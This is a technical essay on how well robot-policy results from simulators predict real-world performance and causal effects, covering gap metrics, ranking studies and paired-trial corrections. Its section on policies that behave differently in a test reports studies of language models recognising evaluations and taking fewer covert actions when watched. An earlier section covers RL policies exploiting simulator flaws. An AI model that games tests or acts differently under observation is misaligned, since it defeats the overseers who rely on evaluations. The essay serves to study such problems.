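Every simulator differs from the machine it represents, so a tester needs to know which simulated results also hold on the real machine. A simulator can rank two policies correctly and still give the wrong success rate for both. Recent comparisons with real robots support using simulators to rank policies that clearly differ, but the simulated success rates can be off by 10 percentage points or far more.

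### The dynamics, perception and performance gaps

Aljalbout and colleagues define two gaps between environments and one between scores. The dynamics gap concerns what happens next. For a state s and an action a, let T_sim(· | s, a) and T_real(· | s, a) be the probabilities of each possible next state in the simulator and in reality, and let D be a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Then

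G_dyn = average over real (s, a) of D( T_sim(· | s, a) ‖ T_real(· | s, a) ).

The perception gap makes the same comparison for sensor readings, where O(· | s) gives the probabilities of what the sensors read in state s:

G_perc = average over real s of D( O_sim(· | s) ‖ O_real(· | s) ).

The performance gap belongs to a particular policy π. If J(π) is the policy's average return, with later rewards discounted,

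G_perf = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |.

The first two gaps are averages over the situations that arise on the real system, so the same table-tennis simulator could have a small dynamics gap for gentle returns and a large one for smashes.

A simulator can have a large dynamics gap but a small performance gap. The errors may not matter for the task, the policy may correct them as it goes, or they may cancel out, as when a simulated ball bounces too high and the simulated arm also reaches too high. Aljalbout and colleagues consider an exact copy of reality neither achievable nor necessary for a policy to work on the real machine. The formula for the performance gap gives the same value whether the simulator scores policies 10 points too low or 10 points too high, but when deciding which policies to release, the first error will delay some good ones and the second will let bad ones through.

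### Where the differences come from

Aljalbout and colleagues list more than a dozen sources of the gap, each with a typical symptom. These are the main ones:

| Source | What simulators usually assume | What can happen on the real machine |
|---|---|---|
| Contact and friction | Bodies touch at single points, and friction follows a simple rule | An object slips out of the gripper |
| Actuators | Motors produce the requested force at once | Fast movements become jerky, late or unstable |
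| Batteries | The voltage never drops | The robot cannot accelerate as hard as the policy expects |
| Delays | Every message arrives immediately | The robot slows down, freezes or makes jerky emergency movements |
| Sensors | Errors are random and always equally large | The policy fails when errors depend on lighting, motion or temperature |
| Wear and heat | Parts never change | Performance drifts over time, and vibrations appear |
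| People | People follow fixed patterns | The policy relies on reactions that real people do not have |

The test set-up can add further differences. Real robots often have safety mechanisms, such as virtual walls that stop the arm, which engineers leave out of the simulation. A simulated reward may also use information that no real sensor provides. For example, the table-tennis reward for a miss depends on a distance that is exact in simulation. On the real arm, that distance would have to come from noisy camera measurements, so the same stroke could receive a different score.

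### How small errors add up

A simulator calculates each state from the previous one, so an error at one step carries over into the next. Suppose the simulator gets the racket's acceleration wrong by 0.1 m/s² throughout a stroke. After t seconds, the racket's position is wrong by ½ × 0.1 × t² metres, which is half a millimetre after a tenth of a second but 5 cm, about a third of a racket's width, after a full second. Contact can suddenly magnify the error, because a ball that just catches the edge of the racket takes a quite different path from one that just misses it. Feedback reduces the error, since a policy that observes the arm and the ball keeps correcting the stroke.

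A standard result, often called the simulation lemma, limits how far such errors can change a policy's score. Suppose that every reward lies between 0 and 1 and that a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. With a discount γ of 0.99, the highest possible value is 1/(1 − γ) = 100. The L1 error of a transition is the sum, over all possible next states, of the absolute differences between the simulated and real probabilities. If this error is at most e in every state, then

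| V_sim − V_real | ≤ γe / (2(1 − γ)²),

where V is the policy's value, meaning its expected discounted return.

The formula follows from a worst-case argument. An L1 error of e means the simulator assigns a share e/2 of the probability to the wrong states. Being in the wrong state can change the value by at most 1/(1 − γ), so each step adds an error of at most e/(2(1 − γ)). Summing over all steps with discounting multiplies this by γ/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, each step adds at most 0.5 and the multiplier is 99, so the total error is at most 49.5 on a scale of 0 to 100. A policy with a simulated value of 75 could then have a real value anywhere from 25.5 to 100, which is too wide a range to be useful.

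The bound is this wide because it covers errors with very different consequences. Suppose a walking robot earns 1 point per step while upright. It never falls in the simulator, but in reality it falls with probability 0.5% at each step, so e = 0.01. If the robot cannot get up again, its real value is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.995), or about 67, and the simulator's figure of 100 is 33 points too high. If it gets up after one step, its real value is about 99.5. The formula gives a bound of 49.5 in both cases because the transition error is the same size.

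Guaranteeing the value to within 1 point would require an e of about 0.0002 in every state, which nobody could verify on a real robot. For continuous quantities, the bound can be uninformative. If a simulator predicts one exact joint angle and the real arm always reaches a slightly different one, the two distributions do not overlap, so the L1 error takes its maximum value of 2 even though the difference may be harmless.

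### How to measure agreement, and how the measures mislead

Because such bounds are no help in practice, testers run several policies in both the simulator and reality and compare the scores. The most common summary is the Pearson correlation. If policy i scores xᵢ in simulation and yᵢ in reality, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages, then

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² ).

An r of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. The simulated and real scores can still differ, since a simulator that halved every success rate would also have r = 1.

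The correlation also depends on which policies the tester compares. For example, a tester might check a perfect simulator, which gives every policy's true success rate, against estimates from 20 real trials per policy. If the true rates average 50% with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, r will be about 0.96. If the standard deviation is only 3 points, r will be about 0.26 with the same simulator, because chance variation in the real trials is much larger than the differences between policies. A high correlation across a mixture of very weak and very strong policies therefore gives little evidence of whether the simulator can identify the better of two good ones.

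Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) looks at the order of the policies and counts a mistake more heavily if the real scores are far apart:

MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |yᵢ − yⱼ| × wrong(i, j),

where N is the number of policies and wrong(i, j) is 1 if the simulator puts policies i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Suppose that three policies have real success rates of 80%, 60% and 55%. If the simulator swaps the last two, the worst mistakes for the three policies are 0, 0.05 and 0.05, so MMRV is 0.033. If it swaps the first two, MMRV is 0.133.

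When all the policies perform about equally well in reality, MMRV is low however badly the simulator ranks them. With real success rates of 60%, 61% and 62%, a simulator that reversed their order would still score 0.017. MMRV can also make a simulator look better than it is when most policies score badly in it. Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, compared several simulations of a robot threading a rope into a clip. Isaac Lab, a general-purpose simulator, had a correlation of only 0.24 with reality. A version of the team's own simulator with uncorrected colours had a higher correlation, 0.71, but a worse MMRV (0.34, compared with 0.27 for Isaac Lab). The researchers explain that almost every policy did badly in Isaac Lab, which left fewer opportunities to rank them wrongly.

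Replay error needs only recordings from the real machine. The tester feeds the recorded actions into the simulator and measures how far the simulated states sₜ stray from the recorded ones over T steps:

E_replay = (1/T) Σₜ ‖ sₜ_sim − sₜ_real ‖².

Replaying recorded actions can make a simulator look worse than it is, because the actions cannot respond to simulated errors as a policy would. It can also make a simulator look better than it is, because it covers only movements that someone recorded. For example, the robotics company X Square Robot tuned its simulated arms until they followed recorded real movements to within millimetres (*X2Real Technical Report*, 2026). But a policy that put a pair of glasses on a wooden shelf in 70% of real attempts failed every time in the simulator. Matching the arm's movements does not test how the glasses behave when they touch the shelf. In the simulator,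 their legs could fold up after a clumsy attempt, leaving the robot in a situation it had never met in training.

### Do simulators rank policies correctly?

Most of the recent evidence comes from policies trained to imitate real demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues scanned each scene with a phone and rendered it by Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many soft coloured blobs and can show it from any viewpoint. Their simulator modelled soft objects as networks of masses and springs, with a stiffness fitted to a video of someone handling the real object. They tested four types of policy, each saved at several stages of training, on three tasks. Each saved version faced the same 16 to 27 starting positions, depending on the task, in simulation and in reality. The correlations between simulated and real results ranged from 0.90 to 0.94.

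Including early, barely trained versions widens the range of scores, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. But the simulator also reproduced a decline that came with further training. On one task, packing a plush toy into a box, the success of one type of policy peaked after 5,000 training steps and had fallen sharply by step 7,000, both in simulation and in reality.

The researchers also removed parts of their simulator to see which mattered. For the plush toy, giving every spring the same stiffness reduced the correlation from 0.94 to 0.69, and leaving the colours uncorrected reduced it to 0.81. For the task of pushing a T-shaped block, wrong friction hardly changed the correlation, but wrong colours reduced it from 0.92 to 0.53. Whether a tester should spend time on physics or on appearance therefore depends on the task.

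Even a perfect ranking of very few policies is weak evidence. *DREAM* (Sato, Matsushima and colleagues, 2026) compared three policies on two tasks, with 15 trials per policy and task. Its reconstructed scene ranked the policies correctly on both tasks, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. But a random order of three policies is correct one time in six, and three pairs of unrelated, normally distributed scores have a correlation of at least 0.98 about 6% of the time.

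*MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026), which presents a large collection of simulated indoor scenes, checks its simulated results against much more real-world data. It compares simulated success at picking up objects with the results of 752 real picking tasks from RoboArena, a project in which different laboratories evaluate policies on their own robots. The Pearson correlation was 0.96, and the Spearman correlation, which uses only the policies' ranks, was 0.98. The comparison for opening and closing drawers and doors used fewer real episodes and was less certain.

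These figures rest on only a few policies, mainly successive versions of π0. The real scenes were also not copies of the simulated ones, and the real scores included partial credit. The comparison can therefore support a ranking of the policies, but it cannot show whether the simulated success rates were right. Even the simulated ranking depended on how the instructions were worded. The original π0 came within 1% of its successor, π0.5, when the instructions used verbs that were common in the training data, but trailed it by 14% with other wording.

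Simulators can also disagree with one another. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five policies on nine tasks in three simulators and on a real robot, using 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real episodes. The tests changed the scene's appearance, the layout, the wording of the instructions or the objects, although one simulator, SIMPLER, did not cover new objects. On average, the Spearman correlation with the policies' ranking on the real robot was 0.70 for REALM, 0.58 for VLA-Arena and 0.40 for SIMPLER.

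How well a simulator predicted the real ranking of policies could depend on the kind of test. VLA-Arena's ranking matched the real one exactly when the researchers reworded the instructions, but had no correlation with it when they changed the scene's appearance. With the changed appearance, the policy that did best on the real robot came first in SIMPLER, second in REALM and fourth in VLA-Arena.

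REALM's average MMRV was only 0.03, so the policies it ranked in the wrong order mostly had similar real scores. Each real score was based on about 45 episodes per policy and type of change, so chance alone could swap the order of nearly equal policies. Agreement on rankings also doesn't establish that a particular change harms a policy in reality as it does in simulation.

### Are the success rates themselves right?

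The reconstructed scenes of Sato and colleagues ranked their policies correctly but gave success rates that were too low. In five of the six comparisons, the simulated rate was 7 to 14 percentage points below the real one. With 15 trials per policy, each gap is only one or two episodes, but the errors all went in the same direction.

A simulator can come closer to real results even without realistic images. In *Contact-Anchored Policies*, Cui, Rayyan and colleagues (2026) built one that gives up visual realism for speed and variety. Their policy picked up objects in 79.9% of simulated attempts and in 70% to 83% of attempts on four kinds of real robot. A rival policy, π0.5, succeeded 20.9% of the time in simulation and 25% in reality (with a margin of error of about 15 points for the real figure). The team also used the simulator to compare versions of its own policy and set grasping thresholds,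 so the comparison between simulated and real results was not completely independent. Kim and colleagues drew on real results from the same project, so the two studies share some evidence.

X Square Robot reports a correlation of 0.84 between simulated and real scores across eight tasks for a single policy. This shows how well the simulator predicts which tasks the policy will do worse on, not how well it predicts which of several policies is best. These scores give credit for completed stages. For outright success, the correlation was 0.74 over all eight tasks and 0.96 over the five that needed less precision.

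A policy can also behave quite differently in simulation and reality even when its success rates are similar. The same policy put a spoon in a bowl in 100% of real trials and 80% of simulated ones. The real robot picked up the spoon on the first attempt, whereas the simulated one typically needed many. With a shorter time limit, the simulated success rate could have been far lower. Testers would notice such a difference early if they recorded the number of attempts and the time taken as well as the outcome.

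### Simulators learned from data

Engineers can also build a simulator without writing equations of motion, by training a neural network to predict the robot's next camera image from its recent images and actions. This is called a learned world simulator. Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, trained one for each task on about 600 recorded episodes in which a person operated the robot freely. Collecting these took one person about six hours per task.

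The simulator built by Wang and colleagues first compresses each image into a compact code. A second network predicts the next code from the recent codes and actions, and a decoder turns that prediction into an image for the policy to act on. Each predicted code becomes part of the next input, so errors can build up quickly. In 192-step tests, earlier models of this type let the robot drift out of position or lost small details. Wang and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a little noise to the recent codes during training, so the network learned to continue from imperfect input. Their simulator can run stably for more than ten minutes.

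The team then evaluated four types of imitation-learned policy, at intermediate and final stages of training, on four tasks with 20 matched starting positions each. Simulated and real scores were strongly correlated on every task. But on three of the four, policies tended to score slightly higher in the simulator than in reality. Sato and colleagues found the opposite error, so no single correction would suit both simulators.

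Stable, realistic video is weaker evidence of the simulator's accuracy than it seems, because the starting positions came from the same range as its training data. The results therefore provide little information about unusual situations. A learned simulator of this kind also has no friction setting for a tester to change. If the tester shifts the actions in ways that nobody tried while recording, the network will still produce a plausible image, but it will be extrapolating. A team that plans to probe policies this way should include similar shifts in the recordings.

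### Policies that exploit the simulator

A policy trained only on real demonstrations cannot have learned to exploit a simulator's errors, but an RL policy trained in that simulator may have. Correlations above 0.9 for imitation-learned policies may therefore overstate how well simulation predicts an RL policy's real performance, particularly when engineers test the policy in the simulator where it trained.

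*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2020) tested nine indoor navigation policies on a real robot and in a simulated copy of the same laboratory. With the simulator settings from a 2019 competition, the correlation between simulated and real success was 0.18. A simulated robot that hit a wall at an angle slid along it instead of stopping, and the policies had learned to use this to take shortcuts that a real robot could not. After the researchers changed the settings to deal with such flaws, the correlation rose to 0.84.

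Testing in a second simulator with a different physics engine can reveal this kind of exploit, because two engines are unlikely to contain exactly the same errors. The scenes from Kim and colleagues load into three simulators, which makes this check easier. If the score drops, the tester still has to watch the failed episodes to see whether the policy was relying on an error in the first simulator or failing because of a new one in the second.

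### Policies that behave differently in a test

A system can also pass a test by detecting it and changing its behaviour. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software that did this in diesel cars. The software used signals such as steering, speed, engine running time and air pressure to detect an official emissions test, and only then turned the emissions controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers wrote this behaviour deliberately, but a policy can also learn it. In Langlois and Everitt's toy world, a policy trained by evolution strategies did so.

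Language-model agents can often tell a test from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from a test or from real use. The best model scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for human judges. Recognising a test also affects behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found that models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being tested. Newer models have overtaken the ones in both studies.

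A small robot controller has no concept of a test, but it may still respond to differences between simulated and real input. Zhang and colleagues tested block-pushing policies that pushed the block differently when the simulated colours were slightly wrong, although nobody had trained them to behave differently in simulation.

### Calibration and randomisation in testing

Calibration means adjusting a simulator's settings until its output matches recordings of the real system. X Square Robot divided its recordings into three groups: one to search for good settings, one to choose between the candidates and one to check the result. Testers who calibrate against success rates need a similar separation. If they adjust the friction until five policies succeed as often in simulation as on the real machine, the agreement for those five proves little, so they need to check the simulator on a policy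 they didn't use for the adjustment. They also have to recalibrate as the real machine wears.

Another option is to adapt the policy to the simulator. According to *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation*, training the policies briefly on data from REALM raised the average Spearman correlation with the real ranking from 0.70 to 0.88. Too much of this training can make a policy memorise fixed movements, which hides how well it copes with new situations. The extra training also changes the policy, so the version tested is not exactly the one that will run on the real robot.

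Domain randomisation randomly varies simulator settings such as friction, mass, lighting and delays. Engineers mostly use it in training, so that the policy learns to cope with a range of conditions that they hope includes the real ones. In testing, it shows how much a policy depends on particular conditions. When X Square Robot varied its test scenes beyond the training conditions, the success rate of its strongest policy fell from 53.9% to 34.3%.

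An average over random settings can hide the settings in which a policy often fails. Suppose that a policy succeeds 99% of the time in nine tenths of the settings and 40% of the time in the rest, where friction is low. Its average is 93%, but a real machine has one level of friction at a time, so its success rate will be close to either 99% or 40%. The tester should report the score for each range of friction and measure the real machine's friction. Randomisation also covers only the effects that the simulator includes. If the simulator treats the robot's arm as perfectly rigid, the simulated arm will not bend at any mass or friction setting.

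## Do causes found in simulation also operate in reality?

A simulator can predict a policy's average score correctly and still be wrong about the effect of a particular change. Suppose the simulated table-tennis arm returns 80% of balls with cold muscles and 60% with warm ones, while the real arm returns 60% with cold muscles and 80% with warm ones. If the muscles are warm half the time, both arms return 70% of balls overall. But an engineer who trusted the simulator would keep the muscles cold, and the real arm's return rate would fall from 70% to 60%.

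A simulator can also give wrong scores but correct effects. If it puts every success rate 15 percentage points too high, the error cancels when the tester subtracts one score from another.

Testers therefore have to check the effects of interventions separately from scores. Kim and colleagues found that simulated scores for picking up objects correlated at 0.96 with real ones. They also blocked the cameras of the policy π0.5, and its success rate fell to 2% without the wrist camera and to 20% without the external camera. They measured these effects only in simulation, and the correlation does not confirm that the wrist camera matters as much on a real robot.

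### Carrying an effect over to a new setting

Because simulators differ from real machines, an effect found in simulation may not carry over to reality. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) sets out the assumptions under which an effect does carry over from one setting to another. An effect is transportable if an analyst can calculate it for a new setting by combining experimental results from the original setting with purely observational data from the new one. The paper's examples concern medical treatments in different cities, but a simulator and a real building can also be treated as the two settings.

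In the simplest case, the settings differ only in how often some background condition z occurs. The analyst measures the effect separately for each value of z in the original setting, then averages using the frequencies in the new one:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)

Here x is the intervention and y the outcome. P stands for probabilities in the original setting and P* for those in the new one.

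For example, suppose that in a simulator a push topples a walking robot 5% of the time on grippy floors and 40% of the time on slippery ones. If 10% of the simulated floors are slippery, the overall rate is

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5%.

If 40% of the floors in the real building are slippery, the rate there should be

0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 40% = 19%.

The tester only has to survey the floors to get this number, not push the real robot. An error of 10 percentage points in the survey would change the answer by only 3.5 points. To find how many of these falls the push causes, the tester repeats the calculation for unpushed robots and subtracts that result from the first.

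Pearl and Bareinboim use a selection diagram to work out which formula applies. This is an ordinary causal diagram with an extra arrow pointing at every variable that may arise differently in the two settings. What the tester can do depends on where the extra arrows point:

| What differs in reality | Example | What the tester can do |
|---|---|---|
| How often the intervention happens by itself | People bump into the robot more often | Ignore it, because the effect of a push stays the same |
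| How common a background condition is | More floors are slippery | Reweight with the formula above |
| How often the intervention leads to an intermediate event | A push makes the feet slip more often | Reweight by how often the event follows a real push |
| How the outcome itself arises | Feet grip the floor differently | Measure the effect in reality |

A missing arrow is an assumption, and the tester has to justify it from knowledge of the robot and the building. The formula also requires z to include every condition that both changes the effect and differs between the settings. If the real robot often carries a load that changes the effect and the simulated one never does, a survey of the floors is not enough. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) describes a procedure that determines from any selection diagram whether the effect is transportable and, if so, derives the right formula.

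### When reweighting gives the wrong answer

The most serious failure occurs when the simulated contact physics is wrong. Suppose the simulated feet grip too well, and a real push topples the robot 15% of the time on grippy floors and 60% of the time on slippery ones. The true rate in the building is then 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 60% = 33%. The formula still gives 19%, because it uses the incorrect simulated rates of 5% and 40%. A million more simulated pushes would make this estimate more precise without correcting it. About 100 real pushes on each kind of floor would very probably reveal errors this large.

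Reweighting can also fail when the tester records a stand-in for the condition that matters. Suppose that in the simulator all shiny floors are slippery and all matt floors are grippy, so the tester records shininess. In the real building, 40% of the floors are shiny, but most of those have a non-slip coating and only a quarter are slippery, which is 10% of all floors. Reweighting by shininess treats every shiny floor as slippery and gives a rate of 19%, when the true rate is 8.5%. Pearl and Bareinboim make the same point with language skills as a stand-in for age. People with equal skills in two cities may differ in age, and so respond differently to a treatment.

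A third mistake is to use the frequency of an event in ordinary operation when the intervention changes that frequency. Suppose a robot's foot slips in 2% of ordinary steps but after 30% of pushes, and a pushed robot falls half the time if its foot slips and 2% of the time if it doesn't. Using the 2% slip rate predicts falls after about 3% of pushes, while using the 30% rate predicts falls after 16.4%. The tester could estimate the 30% rate by recording how often the real robot slips when people accidentally bump into it. But if most of these bumps happen at a wet entrance, the water would cause some of the slips, and the estimate would be too high for the rest of the building.

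### What a policy carries with it

Robot testers can run the same neural network in the simulator and on the robot, and given identical observations, it chooses its actions in the same way in both. Medical researchers lack this advantage because patients in two cities are different people.

A change to the surroundings can affect the outcome through the sensors, the policy and the physics. If the tester finds that a policy follows the floor of a maze and ignores the reward, this should hold in reality as long as the real floor looks enough like the simulated one. For a finding that a little more torque would stop a pendulum from tipping over, the simulator also has to model the motor and the friction accurately. Over a whole episode, findings about the policy depend on the physics too, because errors in the physics soon lead to different observations. In *Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation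 for Embodied AI*, Cohen (2022) states the general requirement that changing the real system and then describing the result in the model's terms must give the same answer as describing the system first and then making the change in the model.

In the simulated table-tennis task, Kekić and colleagues found that swinging too early lowers the return. They averaged their figures over the simulated balls, and a tester could reweight them if the real launcher served a different mix. A delay in the real muscles would be harder to deal with, because the same shift in pressure would move the racket later in the stroke and the heat maps could highlight the wrong moments.

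### Comparing the same changes in simulation and on robot arms

Pumacay, Singh and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to check directly whether effects found in simulation also occur in reality. Their benchmark, *THE COLOSSEUM*, has 20 simulated tasks for a robot arm and 14 kinds of change, including changes to colour, lighting, camera position, friction and mass. They rebuilt four of the tasks with 3D-printed copies of the simulated objects. They trained one policy on real demonstrations and another of the same type on simulated ones. Each policy was tested in the environment it was trained for, with three runs of 10 episodes per condition.

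Overall, a straight-line fit to simulated success accounted for about 61% of the variation in real success (R² = 0.614). R² was between 0.74 and 0.94 for seven kinds of change, such as the colour of the table or the presence of extra objects, but between 0.46 and 0.52 for the colour of the handled object, the texture of the table and the position of the camera.

These separate figures don't measure whether a change has the same effect in simulation and in reality. Pumacay and colleagues calculated each one across different tasks under the same change, and a task that is hard in simulation tends to be hard in reality too. If a change halved every success rate in simulation and did nothing in reality, an R² of 1 before the change would still be 1 after it.

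The success rates are more useful here. The two policies' success rates differed by 6.67 percentage points without any change, and by less than 5 points with each of five changes: the table's texture, the table's colour, the object's texture, the light and the number of extra objects. The simulated and real effects of each change can therefore differ by at most about 12 points, even for the table's texture, which had a mediocre R². On the real arm, changing the colour of the handled object reduced success by 82.6%, while changing its size raised success slightly.

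The comparison still has two weaknesses. The policies were trained on different data, so a mismatch between simulated and real results could come from the training rather than the simulator. The simulated changes also include friction and mass, but the real set-up varied only appearance, size, extra objects and camera position, so the effects of friction and mass were not tested in reality.

Colosseum V2, by Morgan and colleagues, is a larger successor to this benchmark. For the 35 combinations of task and condition that they also tested on a real arm, all with a single policy of a type called ACT, they fitted this line, with success rates in per cent:

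simulated success = 0.86 × real success + 15.1

A real success rate of 50% corresponds to 58.1% in simulation, and 20% corresponds to 32.3%, so a real drop of 30 points appears as a drop of about 26 points in simulation. Individual combinations can be much further off, since R² was only 0.49. The fitted line also mixes differences between tasks with differences between conditions, so its slope doesn't measure only how well effects carry over.

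To compare simulation and hardware more directly, Morgan and colleagues divided the success rate under each change by the rate without it. If success falls from 50% to 40%, for example, the policy keeps 80% of its performance. These relative figures differed between simulation and hardware by 12.3 percentage points on average. In simulation, visual changes reduced ACT's success rate on single-arm tasks by about 29%, so the typical error is less than half the typical visual effect. Simulation is therefore accurate enough to identify the most damaging changes but not to rank mild ones.

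Some of the 12.3 points may be due to chance. If a policy succeeds half the time both with and without a change, and the tester runs 20 real trials of each, the ratio of the two success rates has a standard error of about 32 points for one task and 14 for an average of five. But one of the seven conditions was an easy test. ACT hardly responded to any change of instruction in simulation, and Morgan and colleagues suspect that it ignores instructions. If so, removing the instruction would have no effect in reality either, even if the simulated physics was inaccurate.

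The REALM simulator provides better-matched evidence. Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues (2025) ran three policies on seven tasks under five visual and physical changes, in nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated episodes. They scored progress through each task from 0 to 1, with equal credit for stages such as reaching, grasping and lifting. Simulated and real progress correlated under each change, and most results lay close to the line where the two are equal. If a policy's scores with and without a change both lie near that line, the simulated effect of the change must be close to the real one.

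Sedlacek and colleagues also looked at whether simulated images affect the policy π0 in the same way as real ones. They replayed one robot movement in both settings and compared which parts of the images the policy attended to. The similarity was 0.85 out of 1, which suggests that the policy processes the two kinds of image similarly. However, attention, like a bright region on a saliency map, does not prove that the policy relies on what it attends to.

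All the policies in these three comparisons learned by imitation, and most of the changes affected what the cameras see. The evidence is therefore strongest for effects that depend mainly on the sensors and the policy. Colosseum V2 treats objects as rigid, and Morgan and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out uncertain friction, flexible materials and surfaces that alternately stick and slip. Its agreement with hardware is therefore not evidence that a simulated push on a slippery floor would match a real one.

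### Predicting the effect of a change from edited images

If a change works mainly through what the policy sees, testers may not need a physics simulator at all. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, predict how much a new condition will harm a policy without running the robot in that condition. Their method has four steps:

1. Take camera images from the start of ordinary episodes and have an image generator edit them, for example to add a person next to the table. A second model checks the edits and discards bad ones.
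2. Feed each edited image to the policy's network and record the internal numbers with which it represents the image.
3. Measure how far these numbers are from those for the most similar ordinary images, and flag the edited image as unusual if the distance exceeds a threshold.
4. Predict that the success rate will equal the share of images not flagged.

The threshold is set under ordinary conditions, where the two policies in the study each succeeded in about 65% of trials, so it flags about 35% of ordinary images. Unusual images and failures may not continue to match when conditions change, so Majumdar and colleagues tested this on a real arm in more than 500 trials under twelve conditions: three colours of light, three table backgrounds, four distracting objects, a person nearby and a different table height.

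The predictions were good, especially for one policy. Across the twelve conditions, that policy's predicted and real success had a rank correlation of 0.8, with an average error of 10 percentage points. For the other policy, the correlation was 0.7 and the average error was 19 points. Majumdar and colleagues consider errors of this size roughly what chance would produce with about 20 real trials per condition. Chance alone would give an average error of at most about 9 points, so their explanation is reasonable for the first policy, but the second policy's error is too large for chance to explain.

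The method also correctly predicted that changing the table height by a few centimetres would do much more harm than having a person stand close by. The new height reduced the success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while the person made little difference. This is surprising because the policy was trained with objects in many positions, so one might expect it to cope better with the new height than with the person.

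To test whether the predictions were useful, Majumdar and colleagues collected about an hour of new demonstrations in each of the three conditions where predicted performance was worst. Further training on these data raised success in those conditions by a factor of 2 to 7. Success also rose by a factor of 2 to 5 with other lighting and backgrounds, where they had collected no new data. More visual variety of almost any kind might therefore have helped, so the improvement does not show that the method chose the best three conditions for collecting data.

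The method's main limitation is that it misses changes that don't appear in the camera images. A heavier object with the same appearance gives the same image, so the method predicts no effect. Even for visible changes, it measures only how unfamiliar the starting image is to the policy, so it cannot predict whether the policy will miss the object, drop it or knock it over. Majumdar and colleagues suggest using simulation for hidden changes such as mass, but those predictions again depend on the simulated physics.

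### Pushes and action shifts on reinforcement-learning policies

The effect of a push depends heavily on the physics, and there is little direct evidence on whether pushes have the same effect in reality as in simulation. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, studied RL policies for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. In simulation, they trained an adversarial policy to make the robot fall by pushing it, giving it awkward movement commands or falsifying its estimate of its own orientation.

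In a simple test, the robot walked forward on flat ground at 0.4 metres per second, and the adversary could push it with at most 100 newtons along each horizontal axis. The first adversary could push sideways in only one direction, but it still learned to topple the robot. After the researchers retrained the walking policy to withstand these pushes, a new adversary that could push sideways in both directions toppled the robot again, mainly by pushing in the direction the first adversary could not use.

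Shi and colleagues also tried to keep the disturbances realistic by penalising abrupt changes. Without this penalty, the adversary tended to jump between extreme values, whereas the real robot's orientation errors change smoothly. The transport formula gives zero weight to a disturbance that never occurs on the real robot, however much harm it does in simulation.

The researchers then validated attacks on the physical robot but left out the pushes, because they could control the forces only in simulation. False orientation estimates and commands are easier to reproduce, since both are numbers that the controller receives. If such an attack works on the real robot, the weakness is not purely an artefact of the simulator. To check the size of the effect, a tester would also have to compare how often the robot falls with and without the attack, both in simulation and in the real world.

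No published study appears to apply the same pushes or action shifts to an RL policy both in simulation and on the real machine and compare the sizes of their effects. The closest evidence comes from imitation-learned policies and mostly concerns colours, lighting and objects. Simulated and real effects may well match less closely for RL policies. If a policy exploits an error in the simulated physics, a shift that disrupts the exploit would greatly reduce performance in simulation but do no harm in reality, where the exploit never worked.

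## How much real-world testing can simulation replace?

An inaccurate simulator can still reduce the number of real trials needed, as long as the tester measures how inaccurate it is. In the best-documented experiments on robot arms, simulation replaced about a fifth to a quarter of the real trials when simulated and real results tended to rise and fall together, and none when they did not. Regulators accept simulation as part of the evidence, and in one case in place of animal experiments, but they expect manufacturers to check the simulator against real data, and real trials still follow.

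### Correcting the simulator with paired trials

In a paired trial, the tester runs the same policy under matched conditions on the real machine and in the simulator. Badithela and colleagues combine a small number of these pairs with many further simulations, in a method they call SureSim. The pairs show how far simulated scores are from real ones on average, and the further simulations give a precise average of the simulated scores:

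estimated real score = average of (real − simulated) over the pairs + average of the further simulated scores.

Suppose that 60 paired trials average 0.70 on the real robot and 0.80 in simulation, and that 700 further simulations average 0.78. The simulator overestimates the score by 0.10, so the estimate is 0.78 − 0.10 = 0.68. This is lower than the real average because the 60 paired scenes were slightly easier than the other 700, with the policy averaging 0.80 on them in simulation compared with 0.78 on the rest. They were probably easier for the real robot too, so the calculation subtracts that 0.02 difference from its average.

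A variant averages all 760 simulated scores instead of only the additional 700, which gives 0.682 here. Badithela and colleagues found that this variant needed fewer simulations to reach its full precision.

The estimate is correct on average however bad the simulator is, because the pairs measure the simulator's error whatever its cause. But the paired scenes must be drawn at random from the same range of scenes as the further simulations. If a tester runs real trials only on easy scenes, the pairs won't measure the simulator's error on harder ones.

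The underlying statistical method, prediction-powered inference, uses a few reliable measurements to correct many easily produced predictions. Astronomers, for example, can classify a few hundred galaxies by eye and use those labels to correct a computer's classifications of the rest. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), a framework for evaluating robots on delicate manipulation tasks, has since used the same method with scenes reconstructed by Gaussian splatting.

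### When do the extra simulations help?

Let s² be the variance of the scores, the same in simulation and reality, and let r be the correlation between the two scores in a pair. The variance of the difference between the two scores, as for two episodes that share a random seed, is

2s²(1 − r).

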